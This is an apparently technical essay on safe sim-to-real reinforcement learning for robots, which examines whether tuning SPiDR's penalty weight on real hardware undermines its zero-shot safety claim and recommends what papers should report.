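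Safe runs don't prove that the conditions hold. The car may stay within budget because the penalty covers the simulator's errors everywhere, because the penalty is too small only in situations that didn't arise in 25 runs, or because the policy had some budget to spare. All three would lead to the same results in the laboratory but different results on a dustier floor.

### Hazards the trials did not measure

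A trial can reveal only the harms that someone measured. On the Go1, As and colleagues limited joint angles because the robot measures them accurately. They were worried that the legs might hit each other and cause a fall or damage the robot, which can happen even when every joint is within its limits. The cost doesn't include falls, so a robot could fall over without using any of its budget, though the researchers reported separately that SPiDR's policies never fell. The cost also leaves out overheating motors and hard footfalls. On the car, it covers collisions and exits from the arena but not near misses or wear on the motor.

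Tan and colleagues measured the drone's clearance from virtual cylinders, which physical objects represented approximately. They measured from the drone's center of mass, so a rotor could cross the edge of a cylinder without counting as an incursion. In their hardware trials, Curcio and colleagues measured completion time and tracking error, which reflect performance more than safety.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a robot arm's policy may still place objects accurately on real hardware while breaking force limits, or avoid collisions while losing the room it had to recover from a mistake. If the cost function omits such a hazard, a policy can stay within its cost budget in every trial and still damage the robot.

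## Whether tuning on the real system undermines a zero-shot claim

As and colleagues used runs on the race car and the Go1 to help choose SPiDR's penalty weight λ, so information about both robots influenced the policies they tested. We can still call the first policy that engineers run on a robot zero-shot safe if its λ was large enough, but not the policy they keep after tuning.

### How the tuning works

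An appendix to *SPiDR* describes the procedure:

1. During training in simulation, engineers record the variance v of the ensemble's predictions, averaged over states, actions and time. They need only its order of magnitude.
2. They choose a range of λ for which λ · v is about 1, so that the penalty is about as large as the cost of a bad step. If v averages 0.02, for example, λ should be around 50.
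3. They run the policy trained with the largest λ on the real system. They then lower λ step by step until the measured cost is close to the budget.

On the race car, As and colleagues tried λ values of 45, 55, 60 and 65, along with 0, which is ordinary domain randomization. They single out 45 as a value that met the budget and performed well. If they ran each value 25 times, as in the main comparison, the sweep took 125 runs. They ran a similar sweep on the Go1, with five policies per λ value.

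The car's sweep tested no λ between 0 and 45, so it doesn't show how far λ could fall before the car exceeded its budget. The positive values are also closer together than the procedure would suggest, since an order-of-magnitude estimate can't distinguish 45 from 65. Further simulation or earlier runs on the car presumably narrowed the range.

As and colleagues argue that, with a large enough initial λ, "the very first deployment of SPiDR is safe". They expect engineers to choose that value using knowledge of the system, such as how closely the simulator matches it. Engineers then use real data only to improve performance, so safety is zero-shot even though performance isn't.

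This is a reasonable position. Engineers who stopped after the first run would have a safe robot, though perhaps a slow one, and later tuning can't change what happened on that run. The procedure also starts cautiously and moves toward the budget, whereas ordinary tuning tries values on both sides of the best one. Any policy that meets the penalized budget with a large λ also meets it with a smaller one, so with a perfect solver, lowering λ would never reduce simulated reward.

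### Three claims about safety

The argument is convincing about the first deployment, but a reader could take it to support any of three claims:

- The first policy to run on the real system is safe.
- Every policy that runs during tuning is safe.
- The policy that engineers keep at the end is safe.

Theorem 4.2 can support all three, because it applies to any policy trained with a penalty at least as large as the true gap, regardless of the order in which the policies run. Suppose 50 is the smallest λ that makes the penalty large enough. The theorem then covers the car's policies at 65, 60 and 55, however often the engineers retrain them, but not those at 45. Unlike Dejavu, SPiDR doesn't need to divide a failure allowance among these policies, because whether a given λ meets the theorem's condition doesn't depend on drawing a good sample.

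Unfortunately, nobody knows where that smallest value lies, and the procedure tells engineers to keep lowering λ until they reach it or pass it. To see why, let V(π) be the expected discounted total of v in simulation, and suppose that training uses up the whole penalized budget:

C_sim(π) + λ · V(π) = d.

Tuning stops when C_real(π) = d. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

λ · V(π) = C_real(π) − C_sim(π).

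At the stopping point, the total penalty therefore equals the amount by which the simulators underestimate the cost. By Lemma 4.1, this amount is at most the gap term. It is usually smaller, because the lemma's bound covers the worst case, in which every error raises the cost. But Theorem 4.2 requires the penalty to be at least as large as the gap term, so both results can hold only if the underestimate equals the gap term. If training left some of the penalized budget unused, the penalty is smaller than the underestimate, and the theorem's condition fails.

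We can follow this process in the two-action example with a simulator error of 0.1 and the looser budget of 5.8. The costly state also provides the reward, so the policy's real reward equals its real cost.

| λ | How often training chooses A | Real cost and reward | Within the budget? | Does Theorem 4.2 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 0% | 5.40 | Yes | Yes |
| 4.5 | 20% | 5.58 | Yes | Yes |
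| 3.75 | 42% | 5.78 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.67 | 44% | 5.80 | Yes | No |
| 3.5 | 49% | 5.84 | No | No |
| 3 | 63% | 5.97 | No | No |

Tuning raises the reward from 5.40 to 5.80, which is what As and colleagues intend, and every policy tried is safe if the engineers stop at λ = 3.67. But the theorem guarantees safety only down to λ = 3.75. The two values are close in this example because the lemma's bound is nearly exact. On a real robot, where the bound is likely to be loose, tuning could continue far below the smallest λ that the theorem covers.

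The safety of the final policy therefore rests on its measured cost, which can be good evidence but not zero-shot evidence. Training a new network with the chosen λ doesn't change this, even though that network has never acted on the robot, because costs measured on the robot determined how cautious it would be. Choosing λ this way also falls outside the researchers' own definition of the task, which their conference poster describes as finding a safe policy "only by interacting with simulated environments".

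### Choosing the first λ

The claim about the first deployment depends on the initial λ, and choosing it takes judgment. The rule that λ · v should be about 1 scales the penalty to the cost of a bad step, not to the simulator's error. The same simulators would give the same λ for a car on clean carpet and a car on dusty tiles, even if they were much worse at predicting one than the other.

Engineers also can't borrow a value of λ from another project. The variance is in squared units of the state, so measuring position in centimeters instead of meters multiplies position's contribution by 10,000. As and colleagues used values of 45 to 65 on the car, but 0.6 was enough in their simulated pole-balancing task. If the largest λ is too small, engineers find out from an unsafe first deployment and can then raise it.

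Tangri and Calliess provide some evidence on how well the rule works, because they followed SPiDR's procedure in their three sim-to-sim tasks.

| Task | λ suggested by the rule | Values tried | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 7 | 7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.03, 0 | 0.1 |
| Navigation | 0.66 | 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0 | 0.1 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 120 | 10, 5, 3, 1 | 5 |

The suggested values were about 70, 7 and 24 times as large as those they kept. This supports the view that the rule gives a cautious starting point, at least in these tasks, but it may be too cautious to use. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to 100, whereas the budgets were 5, 8 and 1.4. A policy can meet such a budget only by avoiding almost every state where the simulators disagree.

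On the frozen lake, no policy could meet the budget with λ = 120, so Theorem 4.2 would have guaranteed nothing. Tangri and Calliess therefore added a requirement to the procedure that some policy meet the penalized budget in simulation. Engineers can check this without running the robot, and the largest λ that passes seems a better starting point than the value the rule gives. That value may still be too small for the theorem, as 3.6 was in the two-action example with a budget of 5.4.

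To find the best λ, they ran each value with three random seeds in the stand-in for the real system. Among the values for which the fewest seeds ever deployed an unsafe policy, they kept the one with the highest reward. In two tasks they tried values down to 0, which removes the penalty. Testing λ = 0 is harmless in a simulator, but on hardware it would mean deliberately running policies that are likely to be unsafe.

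Tangri and Calliess remark that SPiDR needed a penalty tuned to each deployment environment, while Dejavu didn't need the same tuning. This is fair, although they also used the stand-in to choose the simulation budget for Dejavu's initial policy. Because of the tuning, their statement that SPiDR used no data from the stand-in is true only of the final training runs. If each tuning run in the running task deployed 30 policies, as the final runs did, and they measured each policy over at least 256 episodes of 1,000 steps, then choosing λ took at least 115 million steps, more than ten times the 10 million that the other methods could collect.

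### Sudden jumps in cost

Even if the first policy is safe, a small reduction in λ can lead to a very different policy. In the earlier example, a car with a budget of 0.1 can take a slow route between two obstacles or a fast route that skids around them. Suppose the simulated costs, including the penalty, are 0.08 + 0.01λ for the slow route and 0.05 + 0.06λ for the fast one, while the real costs are 0.08 and 0.11.

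At λ = 1, only the slow route is within the penalized budget. At λ = 0.84, the fast route's penalized cost is 0.1004, still over budget, so the car keeps to the slow route and its real cost stays at 0.08. At λ = 0.83, the fast route's penalized cost is 0.0998, so a solver that maximizes reward switches to it, and the real cost rises to 0.11. The engineers had no warning, because the measured cost hadn't changed since they started.

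A policy that chose between the routes at random could change more gradually, as in the two-action example. But deep learning algorithms often learn only one way of doing a task, and retraining with a different random seed can change the result even when λ stays the same. A good result at one λ is therefore weak evidence about the result at the next lower value.

### Stopping at a noisy estimate

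The measured cost is also an average over a limited number of runs. If engineers stop tuning when that average equals the budget, and the measurement is as likely to be too low as too high, the true cost will exceed the budget in roughly half of all cases.

A slightly more careful rule is to keep lowering λ while the measured cost is within the budget, then return to the last policy that passed. Suppose successive values of λ give policies with true costs of 75%, 85%, 95%, 105% and 115% of the budget, and each measured average has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10% of the budget. The table shows how often the rule fails, with and without a safety margin.

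| Engineers continue while the measured cost is at most | Chance of running an over-budget policy during tuning | Chance that the final policy is over budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the budget | 64% | 20% |
| 90% of the budget | 20% | 1.3% |
| 80% of the budget | 1.4% | less than 0.01% |

Without a margin, one tuning effort in five ends with an unsafe policy. In each case the measured cost was within the budget, since the engineers would otherwise have rejected the policy. If a paper reported only the final policy and its measured cost, readers couldn't tell that the policy was unsafe. Measuring the cost in new runs after choosing λ would remove this bias, because luck in the earlier runs wouldn't carry over.

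A margin of two standard deviations nearly eliminates both risks in this example, but it limits performance, because in about four cases out of five the engineers end up with the policy they started with. The margin also has to reflect the true uncertainty, and five or ten runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, particularly when collisions are rare. Hoeffding's inequality gives guaranteed margins, but with so few runs they would be too wide to allow much tuning.

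A margin protects the robot only if the cost changes gradually. In the example of the two routes, a measured cost of 0.08 is 80% of the budget and would pass even the strictest rule in the table, but the next policy is over budget. Engineers also need some reason to believe the next policy is safe before they run it.

### Limiting each step

Safe Bayesian optimization assumes a limit on how abruptly results can change between settings, which makes it possible to judge whether an untested setting is safe. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Sui, Gotovos and colleagues start from a setting known to be safe and fit a statistical model to the results so far. The model estimates the result for every setting, including untried ones, and gives an uncertainty for each estimate. They test a new setting only if the existing results show, with high confidence, that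 it is safe.

We can apply a simplified version of this idea to λ. Let U(λ) be an upper confidence limit on the real cost at a value already tested, and suppose that the cost rises by at most K for each unit by which λ falls. Engineers may then try a lower value λ′ if

U(λ) + K · (λ − λ′) ≤ d.

Suppose the budget is 10, K is 0.3, and runs at λ = 65 give an upper confidence limit of 4 on the cost. The engineers may then lower λ by at most 20, to 45. If the upper limit there is 7, they may lower λ by up to another 10, to 35. If the limit at 35 is 9.1, they may lower it by up to another 3. The steps shrink as the cost approaches the budget. As long as all the confidence limits hold and K is correct, every policy that runs during tuning is safe, and so is the final one.

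This method can't establish that the first policy is safe, but SPiDR's most cautious policy could serve as the starting point. Choosing K is harder, because no finite K describes a solver that switches suddenly from one route to another, and engineers can't discover such a switch by measuring costs at settings above it. They would do better to tune something that changes the robot's behavior gradually, such as a cap on the speed of one fixed policy.

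*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) uses safe Bayesian optimization to choose among policies trained in simulation. As and colleagues credit it with strong results on real robots, but distinguish it from SPiDR because it needs data from the real system. That distinction holds for SPiDR's first deployment but largely disappears once engineers start to tune λ, because they are also using real runs to choose among simulation-trained policies, in this case those trained with λ between 45 and 65. SafeAPT at least considers the safety of each trial as part of its search.

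Engineers could also use Dejavu to test each less cautious policy on records of the previous one. However, they would have to fix the sequence of λ values in advance, because Dejavu's theorem doesn't cover candidates chosen using those records. Or they could use SOOPER's arrangement, in which a less cautious policy is in control and the most cautious one is the fallback.

### Adjusting caution while the robot runs

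In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), Han and Feng train one policy in simulation and, instead of retraining it, make it more or less cautious during deployment. Besides the state, the policy receives a short list of numbers, z, that summarizes the robot's surroundings and physics, such as the floor's grip. A neural network estimates z from the transitions the robot has recorded, and the estimate improves as the robot records more.

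A second network predicts the range of possible future costs for each action. A setting η between 0 and 1 determines how much of that range the program averages over. At η = 0, it averages over all outcomes, while at η = 0.9 it averages over only the worst 10%. If the average for the proposed action exceeds the budget, the program adjusts the action in small steps to lower the average. The robot starts with a high η and lowers it as the estimate of z improves.

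In Theorem 5.3, the real cost stays within the budget if

Δ(η) ≥ L · ε(N).

Here ε(N) is the expected error in z after N recorded transitions, L is the largest rate at which the expected cost changes with z, and Δ(η) is the reduction in cost from the extra caution. If L is 4, caution has to reduce the cost by 2 units when the error is 0.5 after ten transitions, but only by 0.2 when the error has fallen to 0.05 after a thousand.

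The theory is weakest at the start of deployment. Theorem 5.4 shows that a suitable η exists only once N exceeds some minimum. Before that, no amount of caution may be enough, so the theorem doesn't show that the first deployment is safe from its first step. Han and Feng also assume that the real system belongs to the distribution of simulators used in training, and they estimate ε, L and Δ in simulation. In practice they use the median of each quantity across simulators, so about half the simulators have worse values. The schedule for η depends on how much data the robot has collected, not on the costs it has incurred, so a robot that keeps hitting things would become less cautious at the same rate as one that doesn't.

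The results are encouraging, although all the tests were in simulation. One task was PointGoal2, the navigation task with vases and hazard zones. In the other, a car had to smooth out stop-and-go traffic without getting too close to its neighbors. Han and Feng set cost limits of 10 and 20 per episode for the two tasks.

| Method | Cost in PointGoal2 (limit 10) | Reward in PointGoal2 | Cost in traffic (limit 20) | Reward in traffic |
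|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |

When Han and Feng removed the adjustable caution in PointGoal2, the average cost rose to 10.1. The cost exceeded the limit early in the deployment, then fell as the estimate of z improved. The extra caution is meant to prevent this early excess. Some of the test robots were heavier than any in training, so the method also worked somewhat beyond its assumptions.

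SPiDR exceeded the limit here, although it had met its budget in As and colleagues' version of PointGoal2. Han and Feng used much wider ranges for the physical parameters in both training and testing. A λ that works for one set of simulators and one robot may not work when either changes.

### Real data from before the first run

A zero-shot method also uses real data when engineers measure the robot to set the simulators' parameter ranges. *DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) makes this step systematic by fitting the distribution of simulator parameters to real trajectories recorded beforehand.

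This step is compatible with zero-shot safety because, unlike tuning λ, it doesn't require the learned policy to control the robot during data collection. A person can drive the car slowly around an empty room to measure its grip, but measuring a learned policy's cost directly requires letting the policy drive. A paper should still disclose the recordings, since a method that needs an hour of real driving takes more work to use than one that needs only the car's weight.

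Fitting the simulators to real data can also make SPiDR's penalty too small. Suppose the predicted next state is proportional to the floor's friction, and engineers use the recordings to halve the range of friction values. The variance then falls to a quarter. If the true gap falls only by half, λ has to double to keep the penalty large enough. The gap might not fall at all in situations missing from the recordings, such as skids. If the simulator omits tire forces, the fitting program may compensate with the wrong motor strength, which could match gentle driving but fail at high speed.

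The same recordings could help engineers choose the first λ. For each recorded step, they can compare the simulators' predictions with what the robot did next and check whether λ · v is at least γ · L_C times the error, where L_C is again the limit on how fast the future cost changes between states. If the error is 1 cm, v is 0.0002, L_C is 1 per meter and γ is 0.99, λ must be at least 0.0099/0.0002, or about 50. Engineers still have to assume a value for L_C, and the check covers only the states in the recordings. But unlike the rule that λ · v should be about 1, it compares the penalty with the simulator's actual error before any learned policy drives the robot.

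### What a paper should report

To support a claim that the first deployment was safe, researchers should state the λ they used, how they chose it and what real data they had at the time. They should also show that the trained policy met the penalized budget in simulation, and report the cost of its first real runs separately from later ones. If they began with a smaller λ and raised it after a crash, the run that crashed was the first deployment. The best evidence would come from fixing λ in advance and then running the policy on several robots that were not used to choose it.

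To support a claim that tuning was safe throughout, researchers need to list every λ in the order they tried it, with the number of policies and runs and the cost of each policy. The list should include any run that someone had to stop. As and colleagues report the car's cost for each λ as a mean and standard error over five seeds, which can hide a single over-budget policy. Runs at λ = 0 belong in a separate list if they were done for comparison, because the tuning procedure would not have included them.

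Researchers should state the stopping rule and its margin for the final policy. After fixing λ, they should run that policy again and report an upper confidence limit on its cost, using only the new runs. They should describe the policy as trained in simulation and tuned on hardware.
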